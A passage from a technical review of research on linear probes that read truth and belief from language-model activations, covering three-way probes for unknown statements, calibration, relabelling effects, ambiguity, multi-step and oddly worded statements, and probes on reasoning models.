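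The model compares the attribute it predicts with the one in the text. Their contributions to the activation cancel if they match, and otherwise leave a remainder whose direction depends on the particular fact. Suppose the remainder is 0 for true examples and 3 or −3 for false ones, and that every activation also contains a constant 1. True examples are then at (0, 1) and false ones at (3, 1) or (−3, 1). No straight line separates these, since the true point lies between the false ones. But transformers rescale their activations to a standard length. After rescaling to length 1, the true examples are still at (0, 1), while the false ones are at about (0.95, 0.32) and (−0.95, 0.32), so a threshold on the second number separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the separation in their trained model appeared only after this rescaling.

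It is less certain whether real text has the required pattern. The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled each mention of an event. About 2% of the mentions were "certain-false", and two mentions from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. But "certain-false" means that the article presents the event as not having happened, so an accurate report that a company did not sign a deal would count. The numbers may therefore show clustering of denials rather than of false claims.

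Tests on a real model, LLaMA3-8B, fit the hypothesis better. After two false sentences about which language someone speaks, the model gave the correct language in the next sentence a probability 4.55 times lower than after true sentences. Adding the mass-mean truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again, as the hypothesis predicts. However, Ravfogel and colleagues doubt that large models use the same mechanism and offer theirs as one of several possible mechanisms.

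In the toy data, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that usually follows it in training. By this mechanism, a model trained on text in which most people repeat a misconception would place it on the "true" side.

### What simple statements cannot settle

Marks and Tegmark use only uncontroversial statements, so their experiments can't separate truth from common belief, as they acknowledge. But this choice makes failures easier to interpret. When a probe misjudges "The city of Chicago is not in the United States", researchers can safely assume that the model has heard of Chicago.

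*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used truth probes trained with Marks and Tegmark's protocol, and another probe trained to separate claims that people of a past era believed from claims that were false even by that era's standards. The truth direction was nearly perpendicular to the past-belief direction, so the truth probes are probably not detecting whether some group of people once endorsed a claim. They could still be detecting what people endorse now.

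Uniform training data can also cause a subtler problem. In a later experiment described on a forum, half of the city statements began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could detect almost perfectly whether a text either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. The model has no obvious use for this combination, yet the probes could no longer detect it after the experimenter shuffled the model's weights. If models freely represent such combinations, a probe trained only on affirmative statements may partly learn to detect whether a statement is either true or negated, but not both, which is the same as truth when no statement contains "not". Any other property that is constant across the training set could cause the same problem. The effect is often limited in practice, since a truth probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob"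 ones.

A probe also needs a threshold for separating true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark subtract each dataset's average activation before applying a probe, and they found that their training sets often did not determine a threshold that worked on new data. The average is a sensible threshold for a balanced set of true and false statements about cities. But a single sentence in a chatbot's reply doesn't come with such a set, and if every statement in a batch is true, a threshold at the average would classify some of them as false.

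The curated sets contain only statements that are plainly true or plainly false. In the source of the "common claims" set, human raters could also label a statement "neither" if it was not clearly true or false. Marks and Tegmark removed statements labeled "neither" and those on which the raters disagreed.

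## Ambiguous, contested and unknown statements

People often want to know what a model believes about less clear-cut questions, such as whether a drug helps with a rare condition, whether a policy worked or what happened last week. On these questions, the model and the labeler can disagree without either being mistaken, or the model can have no view. This makes a probe's score hard to interpret, even if the probe did well on statements about cities.

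### When the label and the belief differ

"A tomato is a vegetable" is true in cooking but false in botany, where a tomato is a fruit. Suppose a labeller uses the botanical sense and marks the sentence false, while a model uses the cooking sense and takes it to be true. A probe that correctly detects the model's state will output "true", and the researchers will count this as an error, even though the labeller and the model judged different claims and don't disagree about tomatoes.

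The model and the labeller may understand a disputed claim, such as "A higher minimum wage reduces employment", in the same way, but the labeller still has to mark it true or false. A probe that matches the label may have detected the model's opinion, or only the answer that this kind of labeller tends to give. Canavan and colleagues had a similar problem when their probes sorted politicians' statements by political leaning instead of truth.

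Other statements leave out context. "The prime minister of Britain is Rishi Sunak" was true throughout 2023, so a model whose training text ends that year could take it to be true, while a labeller in 2026 would mark it false. Sometimes the subject is missing from the model's training text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A labeller can check a map and mark this false, but a model trained on no text that mentions Bissau has no grounds for a belief, and a probe with two possible answers must still give one of them.

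Such cases limit how well a correct measurement of belief can score. If the model's beliefs differ from the labels on 20 of 100 statements, a probe that reads those beliefs perfectly will score 80%. A probe that scores 90% must match the label instead of the model's belief on at least 10 of those 20 statements, because it can get at most 80 correct answers from the rest.

| Probe | Correct on the 80 agreed statements | Correct on the 20 others | Accuracy | Match with the model's beliefs |
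|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads beliefs perfectly | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Scores 90%, best case | 80 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Scores 90%, worst case | 70 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| Reads labels perfectly | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |

A researcher who picks the most accurate probe would choose one that predicts the labels over one that tracks the model's beliefs. A probe can find the labeller's answer in the activations because the model probably also represents the botanical meaning of "vegetable", or what a biology teacher would say.

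The 20% figure is invented. The real share is probably close to zero for well-known cities. Nobody knows the share for harder statements, because finding out would require a way to measure the model's beliefs.

### What a score of 0.5 means

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) proposes a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. A statement φ is true for a model if the support it gets from the model's knowledge K, written P(φ | K), reaches a threshold, and false if the support for its negation reaches a threshold. Otherwise it is neither. For example, if both thresholds are 0.9, a statement with support of 0.6 whose negation has support of 0.4 is neither.

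They reject three assumptions behind earlier probes. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis. Unknown statements could still sit in the middle of that axis, but somebody has to check that they do. The second is that the truth signal is at the last token, when it might appear earlier and be gone by the full stop. The third is that human labels match what the model knows, and here they also criticize the scores themselves.

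The sigmoid keeps a probe's output between 0 and 1, but it doesn't make the output calibrated. Without calibration, a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't read the activation.

Calibration doesn't fully solve this. If a probe gives 0.8 to 100 statements and 80 of them are labeled "true", the probe is perfectly calibrated on them. But the model could be certain about each one, taking 80 to be true and 20 to be false, in which case the 0.8 describes the probe's uncertainty and not the model's.

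Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, object that trivially incoherent estimators can also be calibrated. For example, if 70% of a set of affirmative statements are true, a method that outputs 0.7 for everything is calibrated on that set, but it would also assign 0.7 to each statement's negation. They report that widely used confidence estimates often look well calibrated but still break the rules that coherent beliefs would follow.

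### A probe with three answers

Nobody outside the companies that train models knows exactly which facts are in a model's training data, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad made statements about things that don't exist. They used a program that learned from real names which groups of letters tend to follow one another, then generated new names. Of 500 invented city names, 310 were absent from a geographical database, and 219 of those remained after web searches. About half of the statements in each set contain "not".

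| Set | True | False | Neither | Example of a neither statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medical indications | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word definitions | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The sAwMIL probe uses multiple-instance learning, which labels bags of items rather than individual items. Here, each bag contains the activations of all the tokens in one statement. If the label is "true", at least one token should carry the truth signal, but the label doesn't show which one.

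Training begins with a support vector machine, a classifier that fits the dividing line with the widest gap between two groups. Every token from a statement that isn't true should fall on the negative side. For a true statement with n tokens, only the average score has to reach (2 − n)/n, which is the average when one token scores 1 and the others score −1. For eight tokens, this threshold is −0.75.

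The program then scores all tokens from the true statements and keeps the highest-scoring ones as positive examples if they belong to the part that determines whether the statement is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". A second support vector machine learns from these individual tokens. The researchers mark where the deciding part begins, so the method doesn't find the right position entirely by itself. They train one such probe for "true", one for "false" and one for "neither", and convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

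Conformal prediction then determines when the probe should abstain. For each possible answer, it computes how badly that answer fits:

misfit = ½ [1 − (probability of this answer − highest probability of any other answer)]

Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for "true", 0.2 for "false" and 0.1 for "neither", and the misfits are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.8. The researchers compare these with the misfits of the correct labels in a separate calibration set, which has 99 statements in this example. If 30 of those misfits are at least 0.25, "true" gets (1 + 30)/(1 + 99) = 0.31. If only four are at least 0.75, "false" gets 0.05, and "neither" gets at most 0.05 because its misfit is larger. The method keeps every answer above 0.1, so only "true" remains and the probe outputs it. If no answer remains, or more than one, the probe abstains.

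This ensures that the remaining answers include the human label at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new statements resemble the calibration statements. Because the guarantee is about labels, it can't fix the mismatch between labels and beliefs that the researchers criticize. For example, they label as "true" the statement that PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors. If a small model has never learned this, "neither" would correctly describe its beliefs, but the scoring would count it as an error.

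### How the probes did

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for random ones and −1 for reversed ones. sAwMIL averaged 0.96 for cities, 0.79 for medicines and 0.87 for words when tested on new statements from the set it was trained on. The table shows how well probes trained on one set did on the other two.

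| Probe | Trained on cities | Trained on medicines | Trained on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference, last token | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Bürger and colleagues' two directions, last token | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Simple three-way probe, last token | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| sAwMIL, only when it doesn't abstain | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The paper's main comparison leaves out the statements on which sAwMIL abstains, which makes sAwMIL look far better than the simple three-way probe. Over all statements, its lead is only 0.02 to 0.04. Most of the improvement over the older probes therefore comes from training on "neither" statements, and the last token seems to hold nearly all the information needed. When the probes score every token and the highest score is used, the simple three-way probe drops to between 0.24 and 0.40, while sAwMIL does as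 well as before. This advantage would matter for ordinary text, where nobody marks the token at which a claim is complete.

The mean-difference and two-direction probes were trained only on true and false statements, and could label a statement "neither" only by abstaining. On Llama-3-8B, the mean-difference probe separated true statements about cities from false ones well, but it also gave most statements about invented cities scores typical of clearly true or false statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the probe relies on spurious proxies. This goes beyond the evidence, because the training data included no unknown statements, and the probe might well misplace them even if it separated the others by truth rather than by a proxy. Still, someone who used this probe on open questions would get confident true-or-false scores where the model had no view.

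The researchers also asked the models directly, with numbered options for true, false and neither. Many models overused one answer. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered "false" for 94% of the "neither" statements about words, while the chat version of Mistral-7B answered "neither" for 85% of the false medical statements.

A model that knows all the countries could reasonably answer "false" to the statement that Staakess is in Marbate, but it should then accept that Staakess is not in Marbate. About half of the neither statements contain "not", so a consistent model would answer "false" only about half of the time. Answering "false" 94% of the time suggests a bias towards that answer.

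### Are true and false opposites?

If truth and falsehood were two ends of one axis, the directions of the "true" and "false" probes should have a cosine similarity near −1. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the directions were less opposed than this, and that sAwMIL's were less opposed than the simple three-way probe's. They also computed an effective rank, which would be close to 1 if the two directions lay on one line and can be at most 2. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the simple probe. They infer that models don't represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

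This doesn't follow, because each probe also has to exclude "neither" statements. Suppose true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 2), so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. The direction with the widest gap between true statements and the rest is (2, −1), which scores true statements 2 and both other kinds −2. For false statements, it is (−2, −1). The cosine similarity of these two directions is (−4 + 1)/5 = −0.6 rather than −1, because both point away from the "neither" statements.

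The same reasoning may explain why sAwMIL's directions are less opposed. Its "true" and "false" probes must also both exclude ordinary tokens such as "city" and "of", which gives them more in common. The result does suggest that statements that are neither true nor false lie off the line between true and false ones. If they were halfway along that line, at (0, 0), the two directions in the example would be exact opposites.

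### Steering towards the right word

The researchers next tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They gave the model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the last activation forwards or backwards along a direction. They measured how much this changed the log-probabilities of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length.

Suppose the forward shift changes the correct ending by 0.5 and the random one by 0.2, and the backward shift changes them by −0.4 and −0.1. The effects of the two shifts differ by 0.9 for the correct ending and 0.3 for the random one. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.9 removes changes that steering causes to all words alike, leaving an effect of 0.6 specific to the correct ending. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide this result by the variation left unexplained and average it over 48 combinations of model and dataset.

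At the stronger of two doses, the effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.411 for Bürger and colleagues' method, 0.334 for the simple three-way probe and 0.155 for the mean-difference direction. The margins of error for the top two overlap widely, so Bürger and colleagues' direction, which was learned without any "neither" statements, had about as large an effect as sAwMIL's. The measure counts a decrease in the correct ending's probability the same as an increase, so these figures don't show whether pushing towards "true" makes the correct ending more likely.

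A difference in tasks may explain why the mean-difference direction had a weak result here, while Marks and Tegmark found that such directions steered best. They changed how a model labelled a finished statement, whereas here the model had to complete one. A direction could affect whether a model labels a statement containing "Latvia" as true without helping it produce the word.

### What invented names can stand for

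Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented names are stand-ins, and that someone should check whether these names capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. The "neither" probe could be detecting unfamiliar strings of letters, such as the two names in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Transfer between the three sets doesn't rule this out, because the same kind of program invented the names in all of them. A statement such as "The mayor of Riga owns a red bicycle" would be a better test, because its words are all familiar but the model presumably has no information about whether it is true.

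*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models represent several types of uncertainty as directions in their activations, so there may be no single state for a probe to detect. A probe trained on statements about invented cities might therefore miss the uncertainty in a vague or disputed one.

Recent news stories contain real names but report facts the model doesn't know. *Does It Know?*, an earlier paper, used recent news to test an extension of contrast-consistent search. The original method's confidence loss pushes a probe towards "true" or "false" even when the model has no belief either way. The extension, also trained without labels, lets the probe answer "uncertain" as well. Excluding the uncertain cases raised accuracy across a range of models and tasks.

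That is useful, but it would also happen if the probe labelled a statement uncertain whenever its reading was poor. For a more direct test, the researchers collected true and falsified facts from dated news articles. The dates show which events happened after a model's training data ends, so reports of them can't have been in that data. Some of these events may still be easy to guess, such as the re-election of a popular mayor, so a model could reasonably rate statements about them as likely true or likely false.

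### Relabelling the neither statements

If researchers include "neither" statements in a probe's training data, they have to decide how to label them. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this decision affects how a probe classifies plainly true statements. The test, called P-StaT in the paper's latest version, uses the three datasets and 16 models from the Trilemma study and adds statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". A language model's training data probably mentions Bikini Bottom but can't mention Staakess.

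They first trained sAwMIL to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved either the invented or the fictional statements into the "true" group, retrained the probe and counted how many plainly true statements went from "true" to "not true". They repeated this with a mean-difference probe. In a third version, they asked the models directly, with the changed definition of truth in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of true statements that changed in this way.

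| Method | Statements newly counted as true | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL | Invented | 2.1 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
| sAwMIL | Fictional | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Mean-difference | Invented | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Mean-difference | Fictional | 23.8 | 46.7 | 16.8 |
| Prompting | Invented | 36.3 | 27.1 | 21.4 |
| Prompting | Fictional | 26.1 | 24.6 | 18.4 |

Dies and colleagues conclude from the sAwMIL and prompting results that familiarity determines how stable a model's beliefs are. The mean-difference probe gives the reverse order, which they attribute to the probe itself. In most of the models, fictional statements lie far from the others in activation space, so adding them to the true group shifts its average substantially.

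That is plausible, but the sAwMIL result may also depend on the layout. Invented statements lie close to real ones, so a probe that must count them as true has to redraw its boundary in a crowded region, whereas a distant group may be easier to include. The groups also differ in size. In the words set, the 3,500 invented statements outnumber the roughly 2,500 true ones, so they make up most of the "true" group after relabelling. Size can't fully explain the result, since nearly 2,500 fictional statements changed only 4.1% of the verdicts in that set. For cities, adding random numbers to the true group in place of real activations changed 1.8% of the verdicts, almost as many as the invented statements did.

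In the probe experiments, a probe's verdict on a clear statement can depend on how researchers label unclear ones. The model itself never changes, so its activations for "Hoagy is a synonym of an italian sandwich" are the same before and after relabelling, and a flipped verdict doesn't mean the model has given up a belief. With sAwMIL, relabelling has little effect on verdicts about cities but changes a third of those about words.

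### Sentences that really have two readings

Few tests use genuinely ambiguous sentences, and those reported here measure whether a model detects the ambiguity, not which reading it takes to be true. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) started from 40 sentences such as "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person may have the telescope. They swapped words to produce 1,529 sentences, only some of which were still ambiguous. When they asked four models whether a sentence was ambiguous, average accuracy on sentences of this grammatical type was between 36% and 53%. Linear probes reached 90% or more.

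They trained those probes only on 142 variants of the telescope sentence. A variant's ambiguity depends mostly on whether its last noun is something to see with, so "binoculars" keeps both readings and "book" leaves one. A probe could therefore score well just by recognizing optical instruments. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) looks for a more general signal of ambiguity in questions from two datasets, and reports that a few of the numbers in an activation carry much of it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but rarely ask the user for clarification.

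In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (November 2026), Nikas, Subramani and Mueller compared ambiguous sentences with rewrites that have only one meaning. They took the average difference in activations between the two as an ambiguity direction and steered models along it. When asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, Llama-3.3-70B normally judged the question clear, but after steering it wrote that the wording could be slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. Overall, steering had a weak effect on the models' judgements of ambiguity.

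Nikas and colleagues also used the ambiguity directions to train models to be better calibrated. On a set of ambiguous questions, a measure of calibration error fell from 0.543 to 0.090. With random directions it fell to 0.136, so most of the improvement had little to do with ambiguity. They say that their results don't establish that they found representations of ambiguity as such. They did not study vagueness or disputed claims, or test whether the models took any statement to be true. Dies and colleagues list disputed claims among the possible extensions of their own test.

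A direct test would run a truth probe on "A tomato is a vegetable", "In cooking, a tomato counts as a vegetable" and "In botany, a tomato counts as a vegetable". If the probe scored the botany version low and the other two about equally high, the model would probably be using the cooking sense of "vegetable" in the first sentence. An intermediate score for the first sentence would be harder to interpret, because the model might be combining both senses or might not have settled on either.

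## Statements that take several steps to judge

"Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." This statement is clear and the facts behind it are well known, but judging it requires placing five cities, counting the German ones and comparing the total with 2. A probe that works on "The city of Paris is in France." may fail here for three reasons. The model may be unable to work out whether the statement is true. It may work this out but hold the result at a layer or token that the probe doesn't read, or in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. Or the probe may have learned something narrower than truth, such as whether a city and a country belong together.

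Training a new probe on the complicated statements helps to tell these reasons apart. If it succeeds on held-out statements, the activations that both probes read contain the information, and the old probe was too narrow. *The Truth Was Never Gone* likewise calls for controls that separate a change in the probe from a change in the activations. If the new probe fails too, researchers can try other layers, other tokens and more flexible probes. Only if all of these fail is the likely explanation that the model can't judge the statements, and even then the information might be elsewhere.

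### "And", "or" and exam questions

In the negation tests of *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, which read one layer per model, Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics. Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B passed on four, Llama-3.1-70B on five, and the assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B on all six. The probes did not create this pattern, since their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the real model. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple statements and tested them on pairs joined with "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, every probe scored above 0.5 on both kinds of pair, but a probe that judges only the last part can score 0.79.

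The probes did clearly better on "and" than on "or" for animals, chemical elements and Spanish vocabulary. Judging only the last part would work equally well for both, so the difference probably comes from how the model handles "or". As in the unsupervised experiments, it may take "A or B" to mean that only one is true. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that reasoning models interpret "or" more literally when they write out their thinking before answering. If half of the "or" statements are true and their parts are independent, both parts are true in about 17% of the true ones. A probe that correctly read a model with the "only one" interpretation would score these like false statements, and its AUROC would be about 0.91 because the model and the labeller had judged different claims, as with the tomato sentence.

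Bao and colleagues also tested the probes on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on trivia questions. The probes trained on simple statements did better than chance on both, and on MMLU they did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This suggests that narrow training data isn't the main problem. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the MMLU probes had only about 4,000 training texts, roughly one for each number in an activation.

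For trivia, the researchers sampled 20 answers per question from the model and kept those that a probe classified as true. This raised accuracy from 55% to 64%. Only about a fifth of the answers the probe rejected were correct, but it also accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers. A possible explanation comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues, whose paper *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and that a wrong answer based on a learned association looks much like a correct one. If the model believes such an answer, a probe for belief should accept it.

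### From one city to six

Exam questions differ in subject, wording and difficulty all at once, so Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks in which the number of steps grows while the subject stays the same.

| Group | Task | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| Recall | One negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| Recall | Two facts | Two city statements joined with "and" |
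| Counting | Two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
| Counting | Five cities | The statement about Germany at the start of this section |
| Counting | Six cities | Separate counts for two countries in one list |
| Arithmetic | One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Arithmetic | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Arithmetic | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

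All the factual tasks draw on the same knowledge about cities, so a failure on the longer ones isn't due to obscure facts. In the false equations, the result is off by 1 to 10, so most don't look absurd. The researchers tested four assistant models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and trained a probe for every task at every layer. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

For the three recall tasks and the two-city count, probes were almost perfect from the early or middle layers onwards. For the longer counts and for arithmetic, they improved only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the two-city count involves no counting. The model can check whether both cities are in the named country, just as it would judge two facts joined with "and".

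At layer 25, a probe trained on the two-city count had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city count, while a probe trained on the five-city count reached 0.82. If the model couldn't tell which five-city statements were true, the second probe would also have scored about 0.5, so inability alone can't explain the gap. Both probes are weighted sums that read the same token at the same layer, so they had access to the same information in the same form. The two-city probe must have learned something narrower, perhaps whether every listed city is in the named country. Knowing that is enough to judge a two-city statement but helps little in judging whether exactly two of five cities are German.

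The remaining gap between 0.82 and 1 is harder to explain. The model may sometimes miscount or represent the total only roughly. It may also count correctly but store the result in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Comparing the probe with the model's own answers would help, but Poulis and colleagues did not analyze those answers.

When they varied the length of the list and trained a separate probe for each length, the score dropped at three cities and hardly dropped further at four or five. Three is the shortest list for which checking that all the cities match is no longer enough.

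Sentence length is still a confound, because statements with more steps are also longer. In the five-city statement, a long list of names puts the final full stop, where the activation is read, further from "2" and "Germany". A probe trained on short statements could fail on any long list, whether or not the statement required counting. The plateau after three cities suggests that length is not the main problem for probes trained and tested on the same task, but it doesn't show how much length affects transfer. A useful control would be "All of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, which is as long as the counting statement but doesn't require counting.

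Probes show a similar decline on arithmetic. A probe trained on equations with one operation did well on new equations of that kind, worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. The probes' narrowness is probably only part of the explanation, because the activations for true and false equations with two or three operations overlapped heavily even along directions fitted to those tasks.

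### A correct sum that one kind of probe misses

A model's activations can encode the right result even if some probes fail to detect it. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, additions of three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign. The model's answers in their data were half right and half wrong. They trained some probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and others to predict the first digit of the correct sum. In the last layers, several kinds of probe were over 90% accurate on both tasks.

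A probe that outputs the digit as one weighted sum failed at every layer. The likely reason is that the model arranges the digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0, so no single scale runs from the lowest digit to the highest. A circular probe instead computes two weighted sums, treats them as a point on a plane, and converts the point's angle θ into a digit:

digit = 10 × θ / 360°

This probe reads a digit from an angle, so 108° means 3. It did about as well as a small neural network and a classifier with a separate weighted sum for each digit. The failed probe was therefore designed to read the information in the wrong form.

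The successful probes might have been doing the addition themselves. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers being added, and these probes were 88% to 100% accurate. Probes for the sum still did poorly at that layer, although the digits needed to compute it were available. The researchers cautiously conclude that their probes refine partial, noisy information about the sum that the model does not fully use.

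The weak results on longer equations may also have another cause. To judge "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", a model has to compute 48 and then compare it with the number in the text. A truth probe could fail because the model has computed the correct result but has not yet compared it with that number.

### Asking whether the statement is correct

A model given only a statement is not being asked to judge it, so Poulis and colleagues repeated their experiments with "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For the three recall tasks, the new truth directions were nearly perpendicular to the old ones. Probes trained on plain statements also lost much of their accuracy on the new prompts at some layers. Directions learned with differently worded questions were similar, including those for a prompt asking for "TRUE or FALSE" and one asking whether the model was able to evaluate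 the statement.

The question also helped some probes transfer between tasks. A probe trained on one-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the recall tasks without the question and 1.0 with it. Probes trained on two operations transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. The question did not improve transfer from simple facts to the longer counts. In the Gemma models, it mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts, so the effect depends on the model family.

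The researchers tested whether any extra text would have the same effect. Putting "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." before the statement, with "Answer:" after it, changed the directions somewhat but did not improve transfer. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made almost no difference. When they kept the question but removed "Answer", the directions were again much like those for plain statements.

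So the full effect needs both a question about correctness and a cue to answer it. By then the model is preparing a reply, and the probe may be detecting that reply instead of a judgment the model makes without being asked. The probe can't just be detecting the word "Yes", since the directions were similar when the prompt asked for "TRUE or FALSE". But it could be detecting a general readiness to confirm the statement, in which case it would share many of the confounds of the model's answers.

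### Unfamiliar wording

A statement can also be hard for a probe without requiring several steps. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements and added typos or stray punctuation, translated them into French and Spanish, or changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar the result was to a model by its perplexity:

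perplexity = exp(−average of log P), where P is the probability the model gives each token after reading the tokens before it

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4; if the probability is 1/50, the perplexity is 50. For a model whose training text is public, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that text.

Linear probes, small neural networks and Llama-3.1-8B's own answers all had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. All three got worse as alterations raised the statements' perplexity. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version, so the decline doesn't come from a probe that had learned something narrower on ordinary text. They conclude that the model's representation of truth breaks down.

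There are two other explanations. The researchers chose the best layer for the original statements and used it for the altered ones too. A model might need a few more layers to recover a misspelled word, so the truth signal might appear later. Typos can also change what a statement claims. They fall at random positions, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" could become "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 7" and still be labeled "true".

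Translation doesn't fit the perplexity explanation well. It barely raised perplexity but hurt the probes more than the other changes did, perhaps partly because of machine translation errors. Negation neither raised perplexity nor lowered the scores of probes retrained on negated statements. This supports the view that earlier probes failed on negated statements because of what they had learned, not because the model lacked the information.

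The effect also differed greatly between models. The slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B, which is almost flat, −0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B and −1.53 for Llama-3.1-70B. The largest model handled negation consistently, but that evidently didn't make it robust to odd wording. Knowing the answer didn't help either. On exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in their normal wording, the probes declined about as steeply as on the full set.

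Unfamiliarity and difficulty can vary separately. "In France, the city of Paris is" has an odd word order but depends on one fact, while the statement about German cities uses ordinary grammar but takes several steps to judge. The two may still occur together in Poulis and colleagues' data, since Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund rarely appear together in a list. Researchers could separate them by writing the one-fact and counting statements in both normal and unusual word order, then measuring the perplexity of all four versions.

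### Models that work through a problem first

When a model judges a statement without writing anything, it has to finish every step in one pass through its layers. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied questions that need two facts in a row, such as the capital of the country Marseille is in. The model found the country in lower layers and used it in higher ones. When it failed, it may have found the country too late, at layers that no longer held the second fact. Feeding activations from later layers back into earlier ones often produced the right answer, so in those cases the model had both facts but couldn't combine them in one pass.

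Reasoning models avoid this limit by writing down intermediate results, which they can read from the first layer onwards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split the reasoning of several open models into pieces that each ended in a possible answer. They trained probes on the last token of each piece to predict whether that answer was correct. The table gives AUROCs for one of the models, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems, from school to competition level, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

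| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on the logic puzzles did better on all three mathematics sets than on new logic puzzles, and on AIME they matched the 0.80 scored by probes trained on AIME. The low scores in the last column are therefore due more to a weak signal in the logic puzzles than to narrow probes, although Zhang and colleagues describe transfer between logic and mathematics as unstable. The signal was also much weaker in a similar Llama model without this reasoning training.

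These probes predict whether the model's own answer is right, not whether the model takes a given statement to be true. A probe can predict success by recognizing easy questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined a model that runs text through the same layers repeatedly. Before the model stated an answer, a probe predicted whether it would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Surface features of the text did about as well across questions. Some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, which question difficulty can't explain.

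The choice of token matters even more in long reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes in *Reasoning Theater* to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS would eventually choose. Linear probes that read one token at an arbitrary point in the reasoning performed near chance, because the information was usually at other tokens. Probes that learned which earlier tokens to weight most heavily succeeded. Zhang and colleagues could use single tokens because they read each one just after the model stated an answer.

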